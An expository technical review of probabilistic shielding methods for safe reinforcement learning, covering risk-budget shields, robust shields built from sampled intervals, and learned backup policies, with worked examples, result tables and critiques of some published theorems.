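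This is the offline version. The online version starts without a log and, after each episode, extends the shield with the choices the controller proposed in that episode. The shield blocks a risky action the first time the controller proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) uses "online" in a different sense, to mean computing a δ-shield during operation, just before each decision.

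Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step would be unsafe, even though harmless actions would no longer have to wait for the next episode. In the five-state model, a robot that enters the left room would get approval for the reckless action there, because none of the allowance has been used in another room during that run. A robot that enters the right room would get approval for the same reason, so the robot would again crash on every run, whichever room it entered. The division of risk must therefore be fixed before the run branches at random.

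The resulting bound applies to each episode separately. An agent that trains for 20,000 episodes with ν = 0.05 may fail about 1,000 times without violating the guarantee. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a designer training a real drone would need a much lower threshold.

### Results on four small models

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone-delivery tasks with obstacles and other drones, and a power-management task in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each task was tested with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The table shows a selection of the results, and the classical shield's failure probability is 0 in every row.

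| Model and agent | ν | Failure without shield | Classical: actions allowed | Additive δ: failure, allowed | Online: failure, allowed | Offline: failure, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, ≈100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Power management, timid | 0.05 | 0.063 | 98% | 0.063, ≈100% | 0.000, 98% | 0.000, 98% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% | 0.000, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
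| Small drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, ≈100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Small drone grid, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55% | 0.014, ≈100% | 0.009, 81% | 0.011, 86% |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% | 0.000, 72% |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

In power management, the additive δ-shield has no effect on the greedy agent, which fails with probability 0.479 with or without it. The online shield keeps the failure probability at 0.047 and allows 84% of the agent's actions, 7 percentage points more than the classical shield. On the drone grids, the new shields give the greedy agent much more freedom than the classical one. The pessimistic shield and the original δ-shield are about as strict as the classical shield in every test. The original δ-shield is this strict because all four models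 have a risk-free policy, so r* is 0 at the start.

The contrast between 0.479 and 0.047 probably overstates the online shield's benefit. Heck and colleagues calculated most values exactly but had to simulate the online and optimistic shields, using 50-step episodes. Under the optimistic shield, the greedy power-management agent failed in about 16% of episodes at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.2, although the shield allowed practically all of its actions. A shield that blocks almost nothing should leave the failure probability near 0.479. The calculated figures probably include failures after step 50, which the simulations leave out. If so, the online shield's 0.047 should be compared with about 0.16.

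Heck and colleagues calculated the offline shield's value of 0.050 exactly, so it is comparable with 0.479. But the shield's log also came from 50-step episodes, so the shield permits only the safest actions after step 50. It allows 85% of actions in the first 50 steps, and the share over a longer run would be lower.

In several cases the new shields gained little or nothing. With the timid power-management agent, they allowed no more than the classical shield. In the corridor at ν = 0.05, every safe shield allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's actions. With the random agent on the small drone grid, the new shields still allowed only 72% of actions after a million steps of data, probably because an agent that acts at random seldom repeats a history. The additive δ-shield allowed 84% there, with a failure probability well under the limit. It was also more permissive for the greedy agent on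 the large grid and still met the limit. However, its construction does not guarantee that it will meet the limit, and in the power-management test it exceeded it.

The timid agent on the small drone grid shows how the impossibility theorem leads to unnecessary overrides. Without a shield, the agent fails with probability 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.2, so an ideal shield would allow all its actions, but the online shield overrides 19% of them. The effect on deliveries is unclear because Heck and colleagues report the share of allowed actions but not the agents' rewards.

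Part of the difficulty is that these shields treat every history separately. Heck and colleagues also built memoryless shields, which decide from the current state alone and so learn from fewer examples. For the random power-management agent at ν = 0.05, the memoryless shield allowed 99% of actions, compared with 84% for the offline shield. For the greedy agent in the corridor at ν = 0.1, it allowed 2%, compared with 20% for the offline shield. An intermediate version would use only the last few steps of the history, but Heck and colleagues leave its evaluation to future work.

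Computing time is not a serious problem at this scale. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second and used at most about 430 megabytes of memory. In most cases, the offline shield nearly reached its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. Long runs are harder to shield. On the small drone grid, lengthening the episodes from 10 to 200 steps reduced the online shield's speed from 2,200 decisions per second to 300. The quadrotor needs only ten decisions per second, but its specification covers 600 steps. With noise at every step, even its 2,001-state grid would hardly ever produce the same long history twice, so a shield that looks up complete histories would rarely find a match.

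### A fully known model

Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the MDP completely, including every transition probability. They expect the method to extend to smaller models that contain only what matters for safety, but this would require a new analysis of the guarantees.

The classical shield is less sensitive to errors in the probabilities because it depends only on which transitions are possible. If a gust is twice as likely as the designer thought, an action that can never lead to a crash remains safe. A saturated shield depends on the exact probabilities and is designed to use up the permitted risk. On the large drone grid, the greedy agent under the offline shield failed with probability 0.200 at a threshold of 0.2. If the real collision risk were slightly higher than in the model, the drone would exceed the limit even though every action passed the shield's test.

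## Agents trained with a risk budget

A saturated shield is safe because its designer divides the permitted risk among the branches before the run starts. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead let the agent decide at every step how to split its risk budget among the possible next states. The agent learns which splits yield the most reward. It must be trained for this purpose, so the method cannot be added to an already trained controller.

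### What the agent carries and chooses

The method starts from an MDP with a known set of unsafe states. Rules that depend on history can be put in this form by adding the monitor automaton's state to the MDP state. The probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state must be at most ν, however long the run is.

The method adds a budget b to each state s of the MDP, so the agent's state is the pair (s, b). The budget is an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from that point on. Every run starts with b = ν. The paper calls b the "safety level", although a higher level permits more risk.

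At each step the agent chooses a probability distribution over its actions and a budget b(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield permits this choice under two conditions:

- The average of the next budgets, weighted by how likely each next state is under the chosen distribution, is at most b.
- Each b(s′) is at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s′.

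The environment then randomly selects the next state, and the agent continues with the budget it assigned to that state. β prevents the agent from saving budget by assigning zero to a state with unavoidable risk. An unsafe state has β = 1, so it always needs a budget of 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate β before training. They use interval iteration, which narrows a lower and an upper bound on the lowest failure probability, and take the upper bound as β. Ordinary value iteration approaches this probability from below, so if it stopped early, the agent could assign a budget too small for any policy to keep to. The method also requires every safe state to have an action whose average β over the next states is no higher than the state's own β. The agent can take that action and give each next state its β as a budget, so it always has a permitted choice.

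### Splitting a budget of 0.1

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action leads to a left or a right state with equal probability. The shield requires

0.5 · b(left) + 0.5 · b(right) ≤ 0.1,

so the two budgets can add up to 0.2. The agent can assign 0.1 to each state, or 0.2 to the left one and nothing to the right one, or anything in between. If the right state has an unavoidable risk of 0.04, it must receive at least 0.04, which leaves at most 0.16 for the left one.

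Suppose the agent assigns a risk budget of 0.2 to the left outcome and 0 to the right, and the run goes left. The agent may then take an action that crashes with probability 0.2, provided it assigns a budget of 0 to every other outcome, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If the run had gone right, the agent would have had to avoid all risk. The run goes left with probability 0.5, so the failure probability from the start is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

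Surviving a risky action does not restore the agent's budget. If an agent with a budget of 0.1 survives an action that crashes with probability 0.05, its remaining budget b′ must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95b′ ≤ 0.1, so b′ is at most about 0.053. In the four-move example from Könighofer and colleagues, taking action B once leaves a budget of zero, so the agent can't take it again.

The agent can also take an action that is too risky on its own by choosing it only some of the time. Suppose its preferred action has an average next budget of 0.15 and a cautious action has 0.05. With a budget of 0.1, the shield permits the preferred action with probability up to one half. In the implementation, the neural network selects a preferred action and an alternative, and the software gives the preferred one the highest permitted probability. If neither action is permitted alone, the software uses a weighted mix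 of the permitted distributions.

### The safety and optimality theorems

By the safety theorem, any policy that stays within the shield and chooses actions using only the state s and budget b reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ν. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, the failure probability is 1 in an unsafe state, where b is also 1, and 0 everywhere else, so it never exceeds b. If the probability of failing within n steps never exceeds the budget, then the probability of failing within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which the shield keeps at or below b. The bound therefore holds for every n, and the theorem follows because b = ν at the start.

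This argument holds however the agent selects among the permitted choices, so it covers an untrained network and even one whose weights change during an episode. Such changes occur in practice because the training algorithm updates the network every 2,048 steps, whether or not an episode is in progress. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for policies with any kind of memory.

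According to the 2025 paper, training can also incur "exactly zero" constraint violations if a suitable safe policy is available for computing β. A constraint violation here is a policy whose failure probability exceeds ν, so an agent that satisfies the constraint with ν = 0.01 may still crash in one episode out of a hundred.

The optimality theorem has three parts. For any valid β, the augmented model has an optimal policy that needs no memory beyond (s, b). If β is exact, this policy earns the highest expected reward of all policies in the original MDP that meet the bound. If β is approximate, the reward approaches that maximum as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy fails with probability strictly below ν. If the lowest achievable failure probability were exactly ν, even the smallest overestimate would raise β at the initial state above ν, and no shield would exist.

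The budget also gives the agent memory that it may need. This problem discounts rewards over time but not failures, so the best safe policy may have to act differently in the same state depending on what happened earlier. However, the theorem concerns the best policy in the augmented model, which training may not find.

Some systems have no shield because the horizon is unlimited. The toy drone from the first section keeps drifting to the edge, and each correction carries at least a 4% risk of a crash. Over an unlimited run it crashes with probability 1 under every policy, so no shield exists for any ν below 1. A designer could make the horizon finite by adding a step counter to the state, but this multiplies the number of states by the horizon. The quadrotor's 2,001 states would become about 1.2 million.

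### Why an existing controller does not fit

The optimality theorem is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can be safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Their five-state model with a left and a right room shows why the two results are compatible. The rooms are equally likely, so with a starting budget of 0.5, their budgets can add up to at most 1. The policy *left only* assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and *right only* does the opposite. The policy *both* would need 1 in each room, so the shield rejects this assignment before the robot enters either.

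The agent therefore decides how to divide the risk among the branches before chance selects one. Shields as Heck and colleagues define them do not take these budgets as input, and the budgets make it possible to tell *left only* from *both*.

The optimality theorem also does not guarantee full permissiveness. Every safe policy passes the shield with suitable budgets, but the shield can reject a policy that behaves safely if its budgets are unsuitable. Suppose an agent acts exactly like *left only* but assigns a budget of 1 to the left room and 0.2 to the right. The average is 0.6, so the shield rejects the choice, although the robot would have crashed with probability 0.5, which is permitted.

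An ordinary black-box controller outputs actions but no risk budgets, so the budgets must come from elsewhere. In the proof of the optimality theorem, the budget for each next state is the policy's own failure probability from that state. Engineers can compute these probabilities if the network's output depends only on the current state and they can query it in every state of a small model. But this amounts to verifying the controller, which needs no shield if its failure probability from the start is at most ν. If the probability is higher, someone must decide in which branches to restrict the controller.

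Alternatively, the designer can fix a rule for dividing the budget, such as giving every next state the same budget. In the five-state model, each room then gets a budget of 0.5, and the shield permits the reckless action with probability at most 0.5 in each. This makes every controller safe, but it also overrides half of the reckless actions of *left only*, a controller that was already safe.

Anyone with an existing controller must therefore accept such overrides or retrain it to take the budget as an extra input and output the next budgets as well. Retraining also makes it harder to switch to another supplier's network. The values of β remain valid, but the new supplier has to train its network inside the shield.

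### Experiments with known models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents inside the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared these agents with agents trained by PPO without a shield and by two methods that learn to respect a cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for violations during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update of the policy. Neither method guarantees safety while the agent is learning.

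| Environment | What the agent must avoid | States in safety model | Maximum steps per episode | Training steps | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | More than 20 fast refills of a data buffer | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, small | Bombs on a grid | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 0.05 |
| Colour bomb, large | Bombs on a grid with changing goals | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Bridge, two versions | Lava on the way to the goal | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.01 |
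| Pac-Man | One ghost | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01 |

Moves go in a wrong direction with probability 0.1 on the colour-bomb grids and 0.04 on the bridge grids. In media streaming, the state includes a count of fast refills, which serves as a monitor automaton. The safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins the player collects.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the shielded agent stayed within the threshold in every environment, both during and after training. On the colour-bomb and bridge grids, where reaching the goal earns 1 point, its return rose to 1 or almost 1. In media streaming, where the agent loses a point whenever the buffer is empty, its return improved but remained below zero. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the safety limits, but the shielded agent clearly outperformed both in all environments.

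The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. The difference was much larger on the bridge grids, where the quickest route to the goal is straight ahead but too dangerous. Unshielded PPO found this route immediately, while the shielded agent had to discover the bridge in one version and a detour around the lava in the other.

The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of violation rates or returns. Such curves could not confirm the bound for the strictest threshold, 0.001, so the evidence for it is the proof. In media streaming, 25,000 steps make about 625 episodes of 40 steps, in which an agent exactly at that limit would break the rule less than once on average.

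Such strict thresholds may have put the other methods at a disadvantage, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested ν = 0.5, with three training runs for each setting. CPO then reached the best policy in media streaming and on the small colour-bomb grid while staying roughly within the limit, but it learned much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. Neither method converged within a million steps on the large colour-bomb grid or on either bridge grid.

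The comparison is also unequal in a more basic way, because the shield uses the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have to learn about danger from experience. The results therefore measure the value of knowing the model as well as that of the shield. In the 2026 paper on robust shielding, the same shield often missed its threshold when it used probabilities estimated from small or moderate samples.

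### Requirements about the risk still ahead

A bound on avoidance limits the risk as seen from the start of the run, but not how dangerous the situations are that the agent passes through. A designer might require that, with probability at least 0.9, a drone always stays in states from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of never crashing. States below 0.6 are those in which an operator might want a human to take over. In PCTL, the requirement is

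P≥0.9 [ G P≥0.6 [ G ¬*unsafe* ] ].

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) shows that the policy with the lowest risk of failure can violate a requirement of this kind. In its example, both thresholds are 7/12. The policy that best avoids the unsafe states does so with probability 3/4, but it stays within the acceptable states with probability only 1/2. Another policy achieves 2/3.

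A drone with a choice of two routes can produce these figures. The valley route leads half the time to clear air, where the drone is always safe, and half the time to a gusty valley, where it crashes with probability 1/2. On this route the drone avoids a crash in 3/4 of runs, but half of all runs enter the valley, where its chance of staying safe is below 7/12. On the ridge route, the drone crashes at once in 1/3 of runs and otherwise reaches clear air. The ridge route is more dangerous overall, but it meets the requirement because 2/3 of runs never leave the acceptable states. Under this requirement, a run that passes safely through the valley is a failure, just like a crash, and some designers would not want that.

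This requirement belongs to continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a fragment of PCTL that Ohlmann and colleagues defined. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions and their negations, "and", and the operator P≥q applied to Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂), where W is the "weak until". This temporal formula is true if Φ₁ holds forever, or until a step at which Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both true. G Φ₁ is the case in which Φ₂ is never true. CPCTL leaves out "or" and "next". Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some of its formulas are not equivalent to any PCTL formula without nesting.

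The restrictions in CPCTL allow an algorithm that finds a policy meeting a requirement whenever some policy would meet it even with slightly higher thresholds. For full PCTL, nobody knows a general method for deciding whether some policy with memory and randomness meets a requirement, and for some slightly richer logics no such method can exist.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, turn this into a training method. For each temporal formula, the state includes a floor, which is a lower limit on the probability that the formula will hold from then on. The drone's requirement has two formulas, so it has two floors. A floor may not exceed the average of the floors assigned to the next states. The inner floor, for never crashing, is 0 in an unsafe state. The outer floor, for staying in acceptable states, is 0 wherever the inner floor is below 0.6.

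Suppose the inner floor is 0.7, the outer floor is 0.9, and two next states are equally likely. Inner floors of 1 and 0.4 average 0.7, but the state with 0.4 is not acceptable. Its outer floor is therefore 0, so the average outer floor is at most 0.5 and the shield rejects the choice. The shield permits inner floors of 0.8 and 0.6 if some policy can achieve them together with outer floors of 0.9.

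Both floors depend on the same future behaviour, so a single number like β is no longer enough. Before training, the algorithm computes which combinations of floors are achievable from each state. The paper's definition of a valid collection of combinations reverses an inclusion, so as printed it would accept every conceivable combination. The proofs need every combination in the collection to be supported by combinations in the collection at the next states. With that correction, the theorems match those for avoidance. Every policy within the shield meets the requirement, including during training, and the best one earns the highest reward of all policies that meet it.

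The experiments covered media streaming, a colour-bomb grid and two Pac-Man mazes, the larger with over 100,000 states in its safety model. The inner threshold was 0.6 and the outer one either 0.5 or 0.9. The published results are reward curves averaged over three training runs, or five for Pac-Man. They don't include satisfaction rates or a comparison with other methods. The curves show that the method can train agents on problems of this size, but the evidence for safety again comes from the proof.

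The earlier avoidance shield would be a natural baseline, because a strict enough avoidance bound also ensures the nested requirement. Under a fixed policy, the failure probability from the current point of a run stays the same on average from step to step. If it starts at 0.04 or less, it rises above 0.4 in at most 0.04/0.4 = 10% of runs, so an agent with a budget of 0.04 stays in acceptable states with probability at least 0.9. Conversely, every crash takes the agent out of the acceptable states, so an agent that meets the nested requirement fails with probability at most 0.1. Comparing the rewards of the two agents would show how much reward the extra freedom under CPCTL adds.

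## Shields built from learned models of the environment

The shields in the last two sections need exact transition probabilities, which designers of real machines seldom have. Designers can estimate these probabilities from samples, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact loses its guarantee, because it can allow actions whose estimated risk is too low. Robust shielding replaces each estimate with a range that very likely contains the true value, and keeps the agent safe for every value in the range. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a chosen confidence over the data, such as 95%, every policy that stays within the shield meets the required probability of safety. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

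### Sets of transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, each action in a state has a set of possible distributions over next states instead of a single one. The common case is an interval MDP, which defines each set by lower and upper limits on the transition probabilities. A policy's worst-case satisfaction probability is the lowest probability of satisfying the specification that an adversary can cause by choosing a distribution from the set at every step.

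The shield is the risk-budget shield of the previous section with one change. Wherever that shield averages over next states, the robust version takes the highest average that the set allows. The bound β on the unavoidable risk must now satisfy

β(s) ≥ minₐ max over μ of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′),

where μ ranges over the distributions that the set allows for action a in state s. Likewise, the average of the next budgets must stay within the current budget under the worst distribution.

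A simple procedure finds the worst distribution. It gives each next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state up to its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until none is left. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.03 to 0.08, to the edge with probability 0.1 to 0.2 and to the centre with probability 0.7 to 0.9. The failure probabilities from these states are 1, 0.05 and 0. The worst distribution is then 0.08, 0.2 and 0.72, and the worst-case risk is 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

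In principle, the agent chooses how to split its budget among the next states, but the implementation uses a fixed rule. It gives every next state its β plus the same extra margin, which is as large as the current budget permits. This is more cautious than necessary, but the network then only has to learn which actions to take.

### From samples to intervals

The Clopper–Pearson method computes lower and upper limits on each transition probability from how often an action led to each next state. Splitting a permitted error τ equally between the two limits gives an interval that misses the true value with probability at most τ. If the model has ψ uncertain transitions, all the intervals contain their true values at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

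If an action crashes with probability 5% and 50 of 1,000 samples end in a crash, the 95% confidence interval for this transition alone runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and all their intervals must hold together with 95% confidence, the error probability τ allowed for each transition is 0.00005, and the interval widens to between 2.7% and 8.4%.

With the exact probability, an agent with a budget of 0.1 would keep 0.053 after surviving this action, as in the previous section. With the learned interval, the remaining budget b′ must satisfy 0.0837 + 0.9163b′ ≤ 0.1, so it is at most 0.018. The table shows how the shield loosens as samples accumulate, assuming the share that end in a crash stays at 5%.

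| Samples of the action | Upper limit on crash probability | Budget left after surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 20% | action not permitted on its own |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 5.9% | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 5.3% | 0.050 |
| Probability known exactly | 5% | 0.053 |

Even a narrow confidence interval for the risk of a single step can leave a wide range for the probability of satisfying the specification over a long run. If a step goes wrong once in 1,000 samples, the 95% interval for its risk runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. For a drone that repeats this step 600 times, the observed frequency implies a satisfaction probability of 55%, but the interval allows anything from 3.5% to 98.5%.

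Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many samples, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% in the model with 1,000 transitions widens the intervals by only about a fifth. The higher confidence seems worth the wider intervals when the required probability is strict. With η = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the probability that the data are not misleading and the run is safe is guaranteed only to be at least about 0.94. If the data are misleading, every run under that shield is affected.

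Transitions that never appear in the samples need separate treatment, because sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. One can assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every transition that can occur has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, once the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than one minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another next state. If the minimum is 0.01, τ is 0.00005 and every sample has led to the same next state, this takes about 1,055 samples.

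### Experiments with robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested six small environments, with 95% confidence and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action.

| Environment | Rule | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | At most 50 fast refills | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
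| Colour bomb | Never touch a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Colour bomb, variant | After touching a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Pac-Man, slippery | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The experiments compared four shields: one with the exact probabilities, one that treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two robust shields, one with knowledge of the possible transitions and one without. The robust shields met the required probability wherever they could be built. The shield based on observed frequencies often missed that probability unless it had large samples, although its agents earned high rewards. With more data, the agents under the robust shields approached the rewards of the agent with the exact model.

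With too little data, no robust shield exists. In slippery Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no policy could meet even the requirement of 0.5 in the worst case. The shield built without knowing which transitions were possible also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unobserved transitions.

The comparison is convincing evidence that ignoring sampling error is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the robust shields meet strict requirements, because each satisfaction rate comes from only 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would support a satisfaction probability of only about 0.936, so support for the 0.99 requirement has to come from the proof. All four agents had a shield, so the experiments do not show how often an unshielded agent would have violated the specification.

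### Estimating probabilities during training

The robust shield is finished before training begins. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead start with no data and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience so far. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

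Their shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the worst-case risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Like the δ-shield, it ignores risks already taken, so it does not bound the failure probability of a whole run. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policies failed in 8.3% of episodes, although the episodes lasted only 20 steps.

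The default intervals have no PAC guarantee either. Brorholt and colleagues also tried PAC intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width for rare and common outcomes. In the worked example, it would put the upper limit at 12.3%, compared with 8.4% from Clopper–Pearson.

In two of the five environments, the difference between shielded and unshielded agents was very large. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table gives the failure probability of the final policies for different lookaheads, averaged over 100 repetitions.

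| Shield's lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In "gravity", a shield with the exact probabilities and a lookahead of 100 steps gave a similar failure probability, 4.5%, but a reward of 19.86. Having to learn the model therefore reduced the agent's reward there by more than half.

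Pessimism about unfamiliar states can also make an agent less safe. In the aircraft task, the agent soon found a tolerable route and took it often, so the intervals along it narrowed. The shield then kept the agent on that route, because safer but less familiar alternatives still had wide intervals and looked riskier.

### A learned backup policy

*RECREG* trains two policies at once, one for the task and a backup that minimises the probability of ever violating the safety specification. At step t, the shield estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup acts from then on. The shield allows the action if this risk is below a limit εₜ, and otherwise the backup chooses the action. The method has three modes, which compute the risk from known probabilities, compute it from estimated ones, or learn it directly without a model.

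According to the paper's main safety theorem, a run fails with probability at most ε if the backup alone would fail with probability below ε and the per-step limits εₜ add up to at most ε. A two-step example contradicts this. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each step's limit is 0.05. At the first step, every action crashes with probability 0.09. At the second, the agent can choose a safe action or one that crashes with probability 0.04. The backup takes the safe action at the second step, so alone it fails with probability 0.09, and the theorem's conditions hold. The shield rejects the first proposed action because 0.09 exceeds 0.05, but the backup's action is just as dangerous. At the second step, the shield accepts the risky action because 0.04 is below 0.05. The run therefore fails with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126, which exceeds ε.

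The proof assumes that the risk at each earlier step is below that step's limit, which may not hold while the backup is acting. The correct bound is the backup's failure probability at the start plus the sum of the limits, because the expected failure probability stays the same while the backup acts and each accepted action raises it by less than εₜ. The true failure probability is therefore below 2ε, and a designer can restore the intended bound by subtracting the backup's initial risk from ε before dividing the rest among the steps. If the backup has no risk of failure from the start, the theorem holds as stated.

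With estimated probabilities, the guarantee also requires a minimum number of visits to every state and action, on the order of

(H*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ).

Here H* is a lookahead long enough to reveal any unsafe action, ε′ is an error allowance smaller than εₜ, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability of misleading data. For 100 states, 4 actions, H* = 20, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3.6 billion visits to each state-action pair, ignoring constant factors. The third mode's guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

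In practice the method does much better than these figures suggest. On a set of small environments, the versions of *RECREG* reached the required probability in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments. Agents using the version with known probabilities earned more reward than those using the earlier risk-budget shield in all four tests, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a colour-bomb grid, probably because they did not have to learn how to split a budget. In media streaming, they kept to the rule in 95.1% of episodes, which is within the margin of error of the required 96%.

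### Continuous systems and learned simulators

These methods count transitions between a finite number of states, but a continuous system has infinitely many. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, addressed this with deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the state and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction) then predicts the next state. They divide the state space into cells and compute an interval for the probability of moving from one cell to another. The intervals account for prediction error, noise and cell size, so the resulting interval MDP covers the real system.

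The shield needs no information about the controller. Where possible, it removes actions until even the worst choice among those remaining breaks the rule with probability below 5%. The proof assumes bounded noise and dynamics that are smooth to a known degree. Reed and Lahijanian describe the policies that remain as the maximal set of safe policies, but the shield can exclude some safe ones. In the five-state model with two rooms and a failure limit of 0.6, the algorithm removes the risky action in both rooms, although a policy that takes it in only one room fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit.

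The shield was tested on a simulated Earth-observing satellite, with 125,000 data points for each mode of operation. The interval MDP had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to compute. In the test, 1,000 simulated satellites each flew ten orbits under a controller that chose modes at random. Every satellite failed without the shield, usually from loss of power, and none failed with it.

However, the guarantee covers only the next two one-minute steps, and only from the 59.6% of cells where the algorithm could verify it. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any cell. The ten-orbit result is therefore an observed satisfaction rate, and 1,000 runs without a violation support an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability of that random controller.

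In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) train a neural network to simulate what happens next for agents that see only camera images. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures and hands control to a backup policy if too many of them break the safety rule. Estimating the probability of a violation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 2,950 simulated futures under their theorem, which is feasible. But the theorem also requires the learned simulator to be accurate in every state. With a lookahead of 20 steps, for example, the simulator's estimate of a 5% crash probability could be off by only about 0.05 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong.

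In one navigation task, their agents committed about 9,400 violations in a million frames of training, compared with 25,000 for an agent that was also trained for safety, using an adjustable penalty. Both figures are counts of violations, not failed runs.

In a related method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will take a simulated car safely to the next intersection. The car then chooses safer manoeuvres more often. On a map where the car sometimes repeats its last move involuntarily, this cut violations during training by 75% compared with a shield that looks one step ahead, and by 98% when the estimator was trained beforehand. These measured improvements carry no guarantee, because the estimator's error is not bounded and the method assumes correct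 rules and noise-free sensors.

### Collecting data before the system is safe

The 1,000 samples in the worked example include 50 crashes. The shield depends on knowing how dangerous each action is, and learning that requires trying the action before the shield can make it safe.

Robust shielding avoids real crashes by using a simulator. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. For the Pac-Man model, taking 1,000 samples of a single action in each state requires 4.6 million simulated steps. The guarantee applies to the simulator, and it carries over to a real machine only if the machine's true probabilities also lie within the intervals. More samples make the shield fit the simulator better but do not reduce the difference between the simulator and the machine.

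Brorholt and colleagues assume no such simulator exists and accept some violations during training. At 5% of steps, their agent picks a random action from the full set, including those the shield would block. When they restricted this exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new routes once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better ones. A classical shield could protect the first runs if designers know which transitions are possible, but it would block the actions whose risk they want to measure.

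The versions of *RECREG* without a known model also learn from experience, so their guarantees begin only after the dangerous learning period. Reed and Lahijanian propose reusing the data that trained the controller. This causes no additional failures, but safety still depends on how those data were gathered. For the satellite, they again came from a simulator.

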